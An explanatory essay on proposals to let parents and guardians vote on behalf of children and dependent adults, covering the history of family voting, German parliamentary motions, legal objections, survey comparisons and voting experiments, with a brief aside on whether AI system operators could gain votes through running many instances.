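# Voting on behalf of dependents, and whether it could give AI systems political weight

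## What does it mean to vote on someone else's behalf?

Voting on behalf of a dependent means casting a ballot for someone whose affairs another person partly or wholly manages. Dependents include young children and adults with a guardian, whom a court appoints to make decisions for someone it judges unable to make them. Most democracies deny children the vote, and many also deny it to some adults with guardians. Reformers have proposed that parents or guardians vote in their place. The phrase "on behalf of" covers several quite different arrangements.

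Take a family of four citizens: a mother, a father, a six-year-old son, and a 25-year-old daughter who has a severe intellectual disability and whose guardian is her mother. The parents have one vote each. The son has none, since most democracies grant the vote at 18 and about twenty countries at 16, according to Wall's *Why democracies need children's suffrage*. Whether the daughter can vote depends on where she lives. Anderson (2012), in *Intellectual Disability and the Human Right to Vote*, wrote that nearly all UN member states withheld the vote from groups such as children and people who lack mental capacity, although a 2006 UN convention had made clear that restricting the vote on the basis of disability violates human rights. Courts have disagreed about such bans.

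A family of four casts two votes, or three at most. In *Give Parents the Vote*, the American law professors Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) think it obviously unfair that two parents with three children and an incapacitated grandparent have the same power in their district as the two adults next door. Whether or not it is unfair, there is more than one way to change it.

### Five ways to cast a vote

The father's own vote is the simplest case. He makes the choice, only he can revise it (at the next election), and he holds one ballot. He may choose badly, on thin information or for a silly reason, but his vote is still valid under election law. Khorasanee and Carter put some weight on this in *Supported Voting*. A person who votes badly is still deciding for himself, while a person whose guardian votes badly for her is not.

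A supported vote keeps the choice with the daughter and adds help in understanding, deciding or marking the ballot. The help may be slight, such as a more accessible polling station if she reads poorly or panics in crowds. Khorasanee and Carter are interested in a harder case, in which she has likes and dislikes, such as a love of music or compassion for animals, but cannot turn them into a political view on her own. An aide would explain the issues to her, question her or argue with her until a preference emerged that fitted her values, and would then cast the vote. They want somebody to be able to correct the aide, so the aide should not be her carer, which would let her complain to one about the other. The aide should also keep written notes and video for an inspector, and other aides should make spot checks. Each voter still has one ballot, and an aide who cast ballots for several people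 should not decide how any of them votes.

Suppose the mother will be abroad on election day and the law lets her name the father to vote for her. He is then a mandated proxy, a person who casts a vote as the voter has instructed. He casts two ballots, but only one records his own choice. Before he votes, she can change her instructions or name someone else. Afterwards, if the ballot is secret, she has only his word for how he cast her vote. The daughter might use a mandated proxy too. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose proposals Khorasanee and Carter take as their starting point, describes people who have settled views but can express them only in ways that a few trusted companions understand. Such a voter needs a translator whose own opinion of the candidates should make no difference to the vote.

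The son has given no instruction, and at six he is too young to give a useful one. If his mother votes for him anyway, she casts a surrogate vote, which is a vote cast for someone who has given no instruction, based on the surrogate's own judgment of that person's interests or preferences. Schemes that let parents do this until their children reach voting age are called Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny. The son cannot overrule his mother, and Kleinfeld and Sachs do not want him to. They argue that a parent votes on her child's behalf "even if she marks the ballot in a different way than her child might", because the law already leaves parents to determine what a child's interests are. Jane Rutherford, an earlier supporter of parents' proxies whom they cite, asked that the proxy be accountable to the child at least "emotionally or legally". Emotional accountability is a weak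 form of correction, but it may be the only one available to a six-year-old.

Kleinfeld and Sachs would extend the same power to guardians, so one parent's ballot could count for more than one vote. Two registered parents of one child would split the child's vote and cast one and a half votes each. Under the same rule, the mother in the family of four would cast two and a half votes (her own, half of her son's and all of her daughter's) and the father one and a half. A surrogate need not be a relative or represent someone already alive. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, describes a proposal by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius for "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of people not yet born.

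Supported and surrogate votes are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan object that when an impairment is severe, the helper contributes so much that the result belongs to the helper, much as a suit is the tailor's work however well it fits. Khorasanee and Carter reply that a bespoke suit still depends on the customer's choice of cloth and buttons. That is a fair answer for a daughter who makes comparable choices about her vote. They concede, without arguing for it, that a guardian's vote of the kind Nussbaum proposes may be appropriate for a daughter who cannot respond to prompts at all.

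Plural voting gives some voters more than one vote in their own right. Graduates of Oxford and Cambridge, for example, once had extra votes in England. If the father had such a degree under this rule, he would decide how to use both votes, and nobody could complain that he had used the second for himself, because it would be his own vote.

### One ballot, two possible meanings

Under the scheme that Kleinfeld and Sachs propose, a single mother with one child would cast a ballot that counts for two votes. A childless woman given an extra vote for her degree would also cast a ballot that counts for two. Officials could not tell the mother's surrogate vote from the other woman's plural vote, because the marks and the totals would be the same.

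The mother has a duty that the graduate does not. A parent is what lawyers call a fiduciary, someone the law obliges to act for another's benefit, and the mother's second vote comes with that obligation. This is why Kleinfeld and Sachs deny that they are proposing extra votes for parents and speak of "extra people" instead. They also argue that the present system already gives some adults extra weight. American electoral districts contain roughly equal numbers of people, children included, so an adult in a district full of children has more weight than an adult elsewhere, without any duty to those children. This is correct, but parents in that district have the same extra weight as their childless neighbours, so it shows that the present system favours some places over others, and does not show that childless people hold a plural vote against parents.

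The duty to vote in a ward's interests is very hard to check. A guardian must first decide what those interests are, and Khorasanee and Carter describe three guardians who sincerely disagree. One picks the party that promises more money for disabled people, another picks the party that promises tax cuts because she thinks growth helps everyone, and a third likes the spending programme but thinks its sponsors are too incompetent to run it. A fourth guardian who votes the way she always has, without thinking about her ward, will cast a ballot that looks like one of the other three. Khorasanee and Carter warn that without oversight a guardian could "vote in their own interests twice". This is capture, a proxy's use of a dependent's vote for the proxy's own ends, and it effectively gives the proxy a plural vote.

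Kleinfeld and Sachs point out that the law trusts parents with more serious decisions than voting, such as schooling, religion and surgery, and supervises them only lightly. But other people see evidence of those decisions, as when a surgeon examines the child or teachers notice whether he attends school, while nobody can see how a parent voted in a secret ballot. The ballot's design adds to the problem, because a mother with a single paper that counts as two votes cannot back one party for herself and another for her son, even if she concludes that their interests conflict.

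### Who has a vote for someone else to cast?

Voting on a dependent's behalf also assumes that the dependent has some claim to a vote. That depends on who belongs to the demos, those entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions. Political theorists call the question of who should belong the boundary problem, and two answers dominate the debate. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, states both in their simplest form. The all-affected principle gives the right to take part in a decision to every person whom the decision affects in a relevant way, and to nobody else. The all-subjected principle gives that right to every person who is subject to the decision, and to nobody else.

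The words "relevant" and "subject" carry most of the load. Robert Goodin reads the first principle so broadly, counting everyone whose interests any possible decision might touch, that virtually everyone in the world would get a vote on virtually everything. "Subject" can mean that the decision legally binds a person, or that the state behind it can coerce her. Neither meaning is free of trouble. Andrić rejects both on the strength of an invented country whose parliament, to save effort, adopts whatever traffic law its neighbour passes. The neighbour's decisions then bind its citizens, yet few people would give them a vote in the neighbour's parliament. (By 2022, in the collection that Bowman edited, he was offering an argument for the all-subjected principle after all.)

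The two principles mostly agree about the son. Cook (2013), in *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, observes that collective decisions affect children now, through schools and family policy, and later as adults, through pensions and the environment. Kleinfeld and Sachs stress that children are also subject to the law, since they owe their government allegiance and must obey it like other citizens. Excluding the son requires writing the exclusion into the principle. Robert Dahl's classic version of the all-subjected principle, which Andrić quotes, does this by beginning with "Every adult".

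The same two words cover the daughter, or at least create a presumption in her favour. Decisions about disability benefits and care affect her more than they affect most voters, and a court order that hands her affairs to a guardian is a very direct use of state power over her. But if being subject to the law requires an ability to understand and follow it, the all-subjected principle may cover neither her nor her brother. The all-affected principle has no such condition, because a person who cannot understand a law can still be harmed by it.

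Membership in the demos does not by itself imply a right to vote, however. Cook distinguishes the question of whose interests a decision should take into account from the question of who should take part in making it. On this view, a voting age can separate members who vote from members who don't, without excluding anyone from the demos. The six-year-old is a member whose interests others must consider, whether through an extra vote for his parents, a children's commissioner, or the parents' thinking when they cast their own votes. Cook admits that this kind of indirect inclusion hid the neglect and exploitation of wives under coverture, the doctrine by which a husband stood for his wife in law, and of slaves, who were treated similarly. He regards this as an abuse of the idea rather than part of it. That judgment is generous, because a wife under coverture had little means of correcting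 the husband who stood for her, and a child has even less means of correcting a surrogate.

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) and similar criticism of the all-affected principle take the distinction further. The paper's leading example, from Robert Nozick, is a rejected suitor who is deeply affected by someone's choice of whom to marry but has no say in it. He can ask at most that the person choosing consider his feelings. If politics works the same way, the son's interests give every voter a reason to think about him but don't give his mother a second vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs assume instead that one purpose of voting is to protect interests in proportion to the number of people who have them, and that no group of citizens can safely leave its interests to another. Most of the disagreement about surrogate votes is over whether consideration is enough or only numbers protect people, which determines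 whether someone sees the mother's extra vote as a privilege or its absence as a theft.

Existing law also treats the family's two dependents awkwardly. The daughter may follow an election less well than her brother does, yet in a country that doesn't bar her from voting, she can vote while he must wait twelve years. Kurunczi compares the debates over voting by minors and by people under guardianship, finds similar arguments used to opposite ends, and calls this a double standard.

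### The same question about AI systems

Besides children and disabled adults, the candidates include future people, non-human animals and artificial intelligence, whose place in the demos theorists have begun to discuss, according to Bowman. Discussing AI systems requires three terms. The developer is the company or group that trains a system. The operator is the company or person that runs it and controls what it does, and is often also the developer. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and a single model may have many instances at once.

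An AI system's operator, like a parent or guardian, would be voting on behalf of something in its charge. But unlike a parent, an operator with enough computers can add a thousand dependents in the week before an election by starting more instances of the system. It also has a great deal of control over whatever preferences they express. Whether an AI system has interests of its own is a separate, unsettled question. If it has none, the operator can owe it no duty, and any vote cast in its name would be the operator's own. If it does have interests, the harder question is whether a surrogate vote could exist for it without giving its operator an extra vote.

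## What is the case for letting parents vote for their children?

Politicians first proposed family votes in the nineteenth century, and most of them meant the votes to belong to the father. Later reformers wanted to give the vote to the child and have a parent cast it. The same parent can end up casting the same number of votes under either idea, but the two ideas need different justifications, and much of the case for parents' votes depends on distinguishing between them.

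### From the father's votes to the child's

France gave the vote to all men aged 21 in the revolution of 1848, and proposals for family voting soon followed. In 1850 the poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine predicted that a father would one day have as many votes as there were old men, women and children in his home, because he thought the family outlasted the individual and was the real unit of society. Jäger, who traced this history for the Law Library of Congress, found that none of the early French supporters wanted women to vote. They hoped family men would end revolutions and keep the country stable and conservative. About twenty years after Lamartine's prediction, Jacques de Jouvenel put a bill before the National Assembly that would have given a man extra votes for his wife, his minor children and his adult daughters. Several factions liked it, but it did not win a majority.

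Henri Roulleaux-Dugage's bill of 1923 instead proposed to extend suffrage to every citizen regardless of sex or age, with fathers casting the votes of their children under 21. The child would thus, at least nominally, be a voter. The early dissolution of the Assembly ended that debate without a decision. France came closest to family voting under the authoritarian Vichy regime, whose draft constitution of 1943 promised a double vote to the father, or in some cases the mother, of three or more children. A father of nine would have had the same two votes as a father of three, so the measure rewarded large families but did little to represent children. The regime never put it into electoral law. The umbrella organisation of the French Resistance campaigned for much the same policy, and in Germany the Kreisau Circle, a group that opposed Hitler, drew on the French proposals in its plans for a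 post-war constitution.

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed parental voting in a few lines at the end of a 1986 article about how governments might respond to low birth rates. He wrote that new members of society "should not be left disenfranchised for some 18 years" and that their custodial parents should exercise their votes until they came of age. He wanted families to have more political influence, which would presumably bring policies that made children easier to afford. Kleinfeld and Sachs, who base their own case on fairness, doubt that an extra half ballot would persuade anyone to have a child, though they allow that better family policy might.

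### The argument from fairness

Supporters of parental proxy voting argue from four premises: children are members of the political community, members need the vote to protect their interests, children cannot vote competently, and the law already lets parents act for them in almost everything else. They conclude that parents should be able to vote for their children too.

To explain what they mean by membership, Kleinfeld and Sachs imagine a German who lives in Germany near an American military base. He follows American politics closely and has good reason to care who becomes president, but he has no claim to vote in American elections because he isn't a member of the American political community. A six-year-old American knows far less but is a member. On this view, being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a claim to vote, so the premise is narrower than the all-affected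 principle. It still covers about 71 million children, roughly 23 percent of the 303 million American citizens in the 2020 census figures. Children already count toward the number of House seats each state receives. Connecticut's 743,209 children in 2020 slightly outnumbered the population of one of its House districts, so they in effect earned the state a seat that other people voted to fill.

The premise about interests rests partly on history. America's founders left voting mainly to propertied men, whom they expected to look after everybody else. Americans gradually abandoned that arrangement, and seven of the seventeen constitutional amendments since the Bill of Rights widened or protected the right to vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs argue that the country lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War mainly because 18-year-olds could be drafted, not because people had come to think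 them wiser.

They also imagine a fault in the vote-counting software that deletes the ballot of everyone whose Social Security number ends in four. Because the last digits are random, the fault would not change results on average, yet the people who lost their votes could fairly demand a repair. This is a good argument for treating the vote as a right, but it supports parents' proxies less than it seems to. The fault took away a choice people had made themselves, without threatening their interests. A parent's ballot can only add weight to a child's interests, because the parent makes the choice.

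The case for giving parents their children's votes is that it would change politicians' incentives. Children are 23 percent of citizens, parents who live with them are 19 percent and everyone else is 58 percent. Parents are therefore only about a quarter of the adults whose votes a governor might lose by closing schools in a pandemic. If every child's vote went to a parent, families with children would cast 42 percent of the votes. (The true figure would be lower, since some parents are not citizens.) Wolf, Goldschmidt and Petersen (2015), in *Votes on behalf of children*, explain the effect with a standard model of elections. In this model, parties competing over a single issue move towards the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side. People without votes don't affect the median. If millions of new votes lean one way, on school spending for example, the median moves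 and the parties follow it. The model also implies that nothing changes if parents' extra votes are spread like everyone else's, and Wolf and colleagues concede that there was little evidence on how parents would use them.

Some people think elections have a purpose other than weighing interests in proportion. If an election is mainly a way of pooling judgment, a large sample of adults is enough. If it is mainly a way of affirming that citizens are equals, children can reasonably wait until they grow up to vote. And if public debate matters most, parents can argue for their children's interests there. Kleinfeld and Sachs acknowledge these theories but set them aside, so a reader who holds one of them can agree that children are members and still see no need for proxies.

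Few people dispute that a six-year-old isn't competent to vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs compare a child that age to an adult in a temporary coma, who remains a citizen although he can't exercise his rights. They take no position on what the voting age should be. If it were twelve, parents would vote on behalf of eleven-year-olds. At a conference in 2011, the economist Roger Congleton objected that women and black people gained the vote once society came to regard them as full citizens, whereas no change of attitude can make a child mature. Viktor Vanberg, another economist, answered that children are already citizens. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether someone else should exercise a right for children or whether they should wait until they can use it themselves.

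Children can exercise many other rights before they reach adulthood. An injured child, for example, can sue through her parents. If she could not, Kleinfeld and Sachs point out, she would have to hope that some public authority took an interest in her case, and they think children are in that position in politics now. Jason Karlawish, a critic of proxy voting, groups voting with jury service and the military draft, which nobody can perform through a substitute. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that elections, unlike juries and armies, are partly meant to reflect each citizen's interests in proportion.

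A bigger difference between a vote and an operation is that the operation affects mainly the child, while the vote helps to govern everybody else. Kleinfeld and Sachs accept this when they discuss parents who are not citizens. Their example is the couple in the television series *The Americans*, Soviet spies with American children. They expect readers to agree that the couple should not vote on their children's behalf, however well they would speak for them in a hospital. So a parent's authority over a child does not by itself justify power over other voters. The community also has to grant that power. It has granted one vote to each parent who is a citizen, and the two sides disagree about whether it should trust that parent with more.

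### How the votes would add up

Under Kleinfeld and Sachs's proposal, a parent's ballot would count as one vote for herself, plus one for each child for whom she is the only registered proxy and half a vote for each child she shares with another proxy. Two parents who share three children would therefore have ballots worth 2.5 votes each, or five in all.

| Household (all children are citizens) | Votes cast by each parent | Total |
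|---|---|---|
| Single mother, one child | 2 | 2 |
| Two parents, three children | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
| The same family, plus the mother's child from an earlier marriage, in her sole custody | 3.5 and 2.5 | 6 |
| Citizen mother, non-citizen father, one child | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Two non-citizen parents, one child | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Giving each parent half of a child's vote lets them disagree without giving any child more than one vote. If officials required both parents' signatures on a child's ballot, the child's whole vote would be lost whenever the parents disagreed, and if they accepted the first parent to arrive, that parent alone would decide the vote. But with half votes, when one parent stays at home, half of each shared child's vote is lost. Haupt (2004), in *Der Zukunft eine Stimme geben!*, mentions letting parents take turns, but he prefers half votes, as does Paul Kirchhof, a former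 judge of Germany's constitutional court.

Parents would register in advance as proxies, list their children and supply proof such as a birth certificate. By default, each parent would receive one ballot with a machine-readable mark showing its weight. A state could also let a mother request a second ballot and vote differently for her son than for herself, though Kleinfeld and Sachs doubt that many parents would do so. The parents' power to vote for their son would end when he reached voting age, and officials could use the parents' registration to enrol him automatically.

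After a separation, the half votes would follow legal custody, which is the authority to make major decisions about a child's schooling, health and religion. A father who has his daughter only on alternate weekends would keep his half if he shares legal custody and lives in her state. If he moved to another state, her mother would cast the whole vote. Jane Rutherford would have favoured the parent the child mainly lives with, who sees more of the child and whose finances are more closely tied to the child's. Her rule would choose the better-informed parent, but it could take the vote away from a parent who still has a say in whether the child has surgery.

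The treatment of non-citizens is harder to defend. No one could vote on behalf of a citizen child whose parents are both non-citizens. Kleinfeld and Sachs would not let the parents appoint a friend to do it, because they worry about vote buying and manipulation. They would treat children the same way when both parents have lost the vote through a felony conviction. They say that current law already denies such children a voice, since their parents cannot vote for them today either. But no child adds to the vote total now. After the reform, each child of citizens would add one vote while children of non-citizens would still add none, so politicians would have even less reason to think about the children of non-citizens than they do today.

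Kleinfeld and Sachs think any state could let parents vote for their children on its own, though some would first have to amend their constitutions. A state that did so would not gain seats in Congress or presidential electors, because neither depends on the number of votes cast.

### What legislatures have done with the idea

No country lets parents vote for their children in national elections. In 2025, Kleinfeld and Sachs knew of no jurisdiction that had tried parents' proxies, and treated this as an objection they had to answer. They think universal suffrage had to come first, and that half votes were awkward before computers. They also suggest that the idea seemed unnecessary when most adults were parents, and say that parents living with their children were still a majority of adults in 1990. That conflicts with a census series they cite elsewhere, in which the share of adults living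 without children rose from 52.5 to 71.3 percent over fifty years.

The German parliament, the Bundestag, has twice considered a motion to let parents vote for their children. On 11 September 2003, 47 members from all the parties in the chamber introduced one titled "Dare more democracy through a right to vote from birth". Haupt, who started the initiative, wanted to remove the age limit of 18 from the constitution, give children a vote and have their parents exercise it in trust. About 13.8 million minors, a fifth of the citizenry, would have gained a vote. His supporters included Roman Herzog, a former federal president, and Renate Schmidt, the family minister at the time. The Deutscher Familienverband, the country's family association, also backed the motion in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Familienverbandes*, though it thought the details needed more work.

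Others wanted young people to vote for themselves. Pau told the Bundestag on 1 April 2004 that her left-wing party, the PDS, had long favoured a lower voting age (*Stenografischer Bericht*, 2004). An all-party majority eventually rejected the motion, arguing that it would in effect give parents more than one vote. Wolf and colleagues date the rejection to 2004, which is probably too early, because the interior committee was still hearing experts on 13 December of that year (Bundestag, *Protokoll 50. Sitzung*, 2004).

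A second cross-party motion, in 2008, suggested letting young people join the electoral roll as soon as they felt able to judge for themselves. When it came up on 18 June 2009, members submitted speeches for the record. Pau (2009), in *Stenografischer Bericht*, asked readers not to dismiss the motion at once, since it had a rational core. The Bundestag rejected this motion too. According to Mehr Demokratie (2025), an association that campaigns for direct democracy, clear majorities opposed both motions, and people outside parliament still make similar proposals. More recently, SRzG (2026), a foundation concerned with the rights of future generations, discusses parents' proxies alongside a vote that children can claim by registering at any age and a general voting age of 16. It warns that the slogan "a vote from birth" could mean either the parents' proxy or the child's own vote, which are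 very different reforms.

Hungarian politicians considered giving mothers extra votes in 2011, when the country was writing a new constitution, but did not introduce them. In Japan, Hirofumi Yoshimura, the governor of Osaka, called in 2024 for people to have the vote from birth, with parents voting for young children. American supporters have come from both left and right. The philosopher Cornel West endorsed the idea in a 1998 book with Sylvia Ann Hewlett, and J. D. Vance, now the vice president, argued for it in 2021. Kleinfeld and Sachs nevertheless describe it as largely an academic curiosity.

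Some German parents already vote for their children in parish council elections. Haupt reports that in the Catholic dioceses of Fulda and Aachen, teenagers vote from the age of 16 and parents vote for anyone younger. This shows that the procedure is workable. But parish councils don't levy taxes or make criminal law, so their elections are weak evidence of whether other voters would accept the results of a national election held this way.

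### Extra votes, or votes held in trust?

German lawyers have debated whether proxy votes for parents amount to plural voting. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires elections to be general, direct, free, equal and secret. Jäger summarizes both sides from a 2017 study by the Bundestag's research service. Opponents say the scheme would increase the number of votes but not the number of people deciding how to cast them, and a childless adult would have one vote to a parent's two or three. They compare it to the old Prussian franchise, which gave more weight to the votes of men who paid more tax. In their view, the constitution's protection of families cannot justify unequal votes.

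Supporters reply that the parent has no extra vote. German law distinguishes between holding a right and being able to exercise it, so a newborn can inherit a house although her parents must manage it for her. Haupt would treat the vote in the same way, with the child owning it and her parents casting it for her benefit. On this account, two parents with three children cast five votes because the family has five citizens, while a childless couple casts two. The parents have two and a half times as much power as the couple if we count votes per adult, but everyone has one vote if we count per citizen. Either way of counting is consistent with the demand for equal votes, though each side thinks its own is the obvious one.

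Letting parents hold a child's vote in trust would require a change in German law. Jäger explains that, on the prevailing reading of the Basic Law, the age limit determines who has a vote as well as who may use it, so a German child has no vote for a parent to hold. Parliament could amend the limit, but the Basic Law forbids amendments that violate the principle of democracy, and opponents think that equal voting is part of that principle. Haupt argues from the same principle that the age limit itself is undemocratic, because Article 20 says that all state authority comes from the people, and he thinks the people include every German from birth. Both motions failed, so the constitutional court never had to rule on such an amendment.

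Haupt also responds to the objection that voting is too personal to hand to someone else. He notes that the Basic Law does not explicitly require people to vote in person or by themselves, that German voters may vote by post or use a helper, and that France and Britain allow wider exceptions. But those arrangements help voters who have already decided, so they are weak precedent for a surrogate who makes the choice.

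American opponents could argue that parents' proxies violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In *Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that kept childless adults without property from voting in school board elections. A childless voter might say that proxies exclude her in the same way. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that she would lose only a say over other people's children, much as she has no say in their religion, and that the Court wanted each resident citizen to have an equal voice, which should include children. Their reading of the case is a stretch, because the Court was discussing residents "of requisite age and citizenship" and so took a voting age for granted. They have a stronger reply to Tom Ginsburg, a law professor who compared the Hungarian plan to property qualifications. Defenders of those qualifications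 believed that owners were better voters, whereas the case for proxies requires only that parents represent their own children better than others would.

Scholars in Germany also discussed giving parents additional votes of their own, but neither they nor politicians took the model seriously because it so plainly conflicted with the constitution. A vote held in trust differs from that model only in the parent's duty to the child, so the reply that parents hold the vote in trust is only as good as the child's means of enforcing that duty. Some supporters have suggested that children could sue their parents to make them vote for a particular party. But a child who could explain to a court which party she wanted would have little need for a surrogate, and a judge who told a parent how to vote would be interfering with a free and secret ballot.

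The sliding rule in the 2008 motion is more promising. A fifteen-year-old who disliked her parents' choices could register and vote for herself, without having to prove how they had voted. Kleinfeld and Sachs prefer a fixed age, under which she would have to wait and hope that her parents listened to her.

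## Would parents' extra votes serve children or parents?

A parent who holds a child's vote could repeat her own choice, vote for what she thinks is good for the child, or vote as the child would wish. Suppose three people are running for mayor. One promises to cut property tax, another to build a primary school, and the third to build a wave pool. The mother of a six-year-old boy wants the tax cut for herself, thinks the school would do more for her son, and knows that he wants the pool. The vote she casts for him would show which of the three uses she had chosen. In most elections this would be harder to tell. If there are only two candidates, at least two of the three uses must lead to the same vote.

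To tell the uses apart, a researcher would need to see both of the mother's ballots, ask the boy what he wants, and measure his interests without relying on her opinion. Ballot secrecy rules out seeing the ballots. There are also almost no real elections to study. The nearest precedents are French Tunisia and Morocco between the world wars, where fathers of four or more children had a second vote. The evidence therefore comes from opinion surveys and experiments in which people vote over small sums of money.

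### Do parents and children want the same things?

Nicholas Stephanopoulos, an election-law scholar at Harvard, agrees that children should count in elections but doubts that parents would vote as their children wish. His paper *Give Young Adults the Vote* (2025) relies mainly on two 2018 surveys in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults and teenagers aged 13 to 17 the same questions. At the time, the typical parent of a child under 18 belonged to Generation X (born 1965 to 1980), and the youngest adults in the comparison were Millennials (born 1981 to 1996).

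| View (percent who hold it) | Teenagers | Generation X | Millennials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should do more to solve problems | 70 | 53 | 64 |
| Human activity causes climate change | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| Racial and ethnic diversity is good for society | 62 | 52 | 61 |
| Same-sex marriage is good for society | 48 | 33 | 47 |
| Forms should offer options besides "man" and "woman" | 59 | 40 | 50 |
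| Approve of Donald Trump's performance as president | 30 | 38 | 29 |

The teenagers differ from Generation X by 6 to 19 points and from Millennials by 1 to 9. But Pew compared whole generations, not parents with their own children. Even if the Generation X figures described these teenagers' parents, the 17-point gap over the role of government would mean only that between 17 and 77 percent of parent-child pairs disagreed.

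Other surveys ask teenagers to compare their politics with their parents'. When Gallup asked American teenagers in 2004, 21 percent called themselves more liberal and 7 percent more conservative. In 2023 the figures were 23 and 14 percent, so in both years well over half gave neither answer. But teenagers can be wrong about their parents' politics. In *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, the law professor Fishkin (2025) cites work by Christopher Ojeda and Peter Hatemi on how party loyalty passes from parents to children. About a fifth of the children they studied knew their parents' party and rejected it, and more than a tenth rejected a party they wrongly believed to be their parents'. Parents who repeated their own choice would probably match their teenagers' more often than not, but they would go against the wishes of a large minority.

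Stephanopoulos also uses the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of American adults. In 2020, 51 percent of parents voted for Joe Biden, compared with 67 percent of voters under 30, whom he treats as a passable stand-in for children. (The survey's parents include people whose children have grown up, which may widen the gap.) Children are 23 percent of American citizens. By a rough calculation, if a vote were cast for every citizen, children's votes would add 11.7 points to Biden's share of the total if they split as parents' did, and 15.4 if they split as young adults' did. That difference of 3.7 points could easily decide a close election. As Stephanopoulos acknowledges, any simulation like this assumes that parents would cast their children's votes the same way as their own. It can estimate how that would affect an election, but it isn't evidence that parents would do it.

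He would give children's votes to young adults instead. An average American census block group, a unit of about 1,400 people, has roughly 328 citizen children and 192 citizens aged 18 to 29, so each young adult there would receive 1.7 extra votes. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *What Is Voting For?*, object that this is plural voting, since none of the extra votes is cast for a particular child and the young adults have no duty to the children. They also ask whether the votes would move to flautists or undertakers if those groups' opinions tracked teenagers' more closely. The objection about duty is a good one, but a survey could check whether young adults' opinions still resembled teenagers', and there is no comparable check on whether parents do their duty.

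Kleinfeld and Sachs reply more fundamentally that a child's wishes are the wrong standard. Parents override those wishes every day, by refusing a third dessert or insisting on a vaccination, and a parent who votes against her son's wishes may be serving him well. Stephanopoulos answers that interests are close to unknowable in politics. A mother knows that her child is a girl, but so does everyone else, and nobody knows whether the girl will one day want an abortion. Looking after her also doesn't teach anyone what public health insurance would cost. Kleinfeld and Sachs point out that voters in general don't know such things either, and that democracies still let them review the experts' work. But this shows only that parents are no worse than other voters, and they would need to be better to justify giving them the child's vote. To show that they are better, the argument relies on how much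 parents care about their children and how well they know them.

### What people do with a second ballot

Experiments can test part of this, because the experimenter decides what everyone's interests are. For *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues recruited 321 participants at two Japanese universities and put them in groups of three. In each group, two voters played the present generation, and a third member, who could not vote, played the future generation. The voters chose between 500 yen for everyone and a split that paid each voter 600 yen and the future member 300. The design follows that of Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015), who described their study, *Hearing the voice of future generations*, as the first experimental evidence on Demeny voting.

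In the proxy version, one of the two voters had a second ballot and a non-binding recommendation to use it on behalf of the future member. Participants decided what they would do in each role before they learned which one they had, so all 162 chose how to cast the proxy ballot. 31 percent cast their own ballot for the equal split, while 73 percent cast the proxy ballot for it.

About 30 percent of participants cast both ballots for the equal split, and we can't tell whether they used the second to serve the future member or to repeat their own choice. Another 43 percent voted for the extra money with one ballot and for the equal split with the other. The remaining 27 percent voted for the extra money with both, capturing the second vote for the sake of 100 yen. So among people whose own choice conflicted with the future member's interests, about four in ten captured the vote. In a comparison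 version, voters received a second ballot without any explanation, and only 18 percent split their two votes, so the non-binding request evidently changed what many people did.

The experiment mainly tested how voters with one ballot would react. They did not become more generous, although one theory predicted they would because a generous vote requires no sacrifice when it can't affect the result. When the other voter's extra ballot came without explanation, support for the equal split among single-ballot voters fell from 35 to 30 percent, a drop that could just about be due to chance. When they knew the extra ballot was meant for the future member, support was almost unchanged, at 38 percent compared with 37. After adjusting for other differences between participants, Kamijo and colleagues estimated that the explanation made a single-ballot voter 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to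 choose the equal split. The dispute over whether parents would have extra votes or votes held in trust may therefore affect how childless people vote, as well as how they feel about the reform.

If we pair the participants at random, these rates imply that the equal split would win about 47 percent of the time with proxy ballots and 37 percent without them. Proxy ballots would therefore help the future member, but by less than one might expect given that 73 percent of them were used faithfully.

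Students can't show how parents would vote, as Kamijo and colleagues say. Miyake, Hizen and Saijo (2023), in *Proxy Voting for Future Generations*, therefore ran a similar experiment with 54 visitors to a university festival and gave the proxy ballots first to people with children under the voting age. The voters could pay themselves 1,400 yen each and the future member 600, pay everyone 1,000, or pay themselves 600 each and the future member 1,400. Thirteen of the 18 proxy ballots (72 percent) went to one of the two options that paid the future member at least as much as the voters, almost the same rate as among the students. Of the nine proxies who had favoured themselves under ordinary voting, five also cast the proxy ballot for the option that paid them most.

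The option that favoured the voters still received 48 percent of all votes, compared with 53 percent under ordinary voting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several people with a single ballot had become less generous, which offset some of the proxies' effect. Miyake and colleagues also found that parents were less likely than non-parents of the same age to choose an option that treated the future member at least equally. This is weak evidence because only 36 people voted, 13 of them parents, and the selfish option also paid the group the most in total. More importantly, the proxies represented a stranger, so the experiment tested whether people honour a request to vote for somebody else. It did not test the effect of love for one's own child, on which Kleinfeld and Sachs rely.

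In an internet experiment published in 2020, Kamijo, Tamura and Hizen asked parents to vote on behalf of their own children. As Miyake and colleagues describe it, a thousand parents of children under the voting age and a thousand parents of older children proposed how much to donate to non-profit organisations working for a better future, and everyone gave the median amount. When the parents of younger children also entered a second figure on their children's behalf, the donation went down. Stephanopoulos takes this as a sign that parents are poor judges of the long run. That may be so, but a parent who gives less to charity has more to spend on her own child, and she could sincerely believe that this was what the child's vote was for. A parent can therefore represent her own child faithfully while doing little for children in general.

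### If parents only repeated themselves

Parents' extra votes could help children even if no parent gave the second vote any thought, as long as parents voting for themselves favour policies that are good for children more than other adults do. Rizzolli, Trombetta and colleagues, in *Enfranchising children through proxy voting*, study this possibility with a probabilistic voting model, in which parties can't be sure how anyone will vote, but a better offer to a group makes its members more likely to support them. Each party therefore has a reason to court every group in proportion to its votes, instead of only the median voter.

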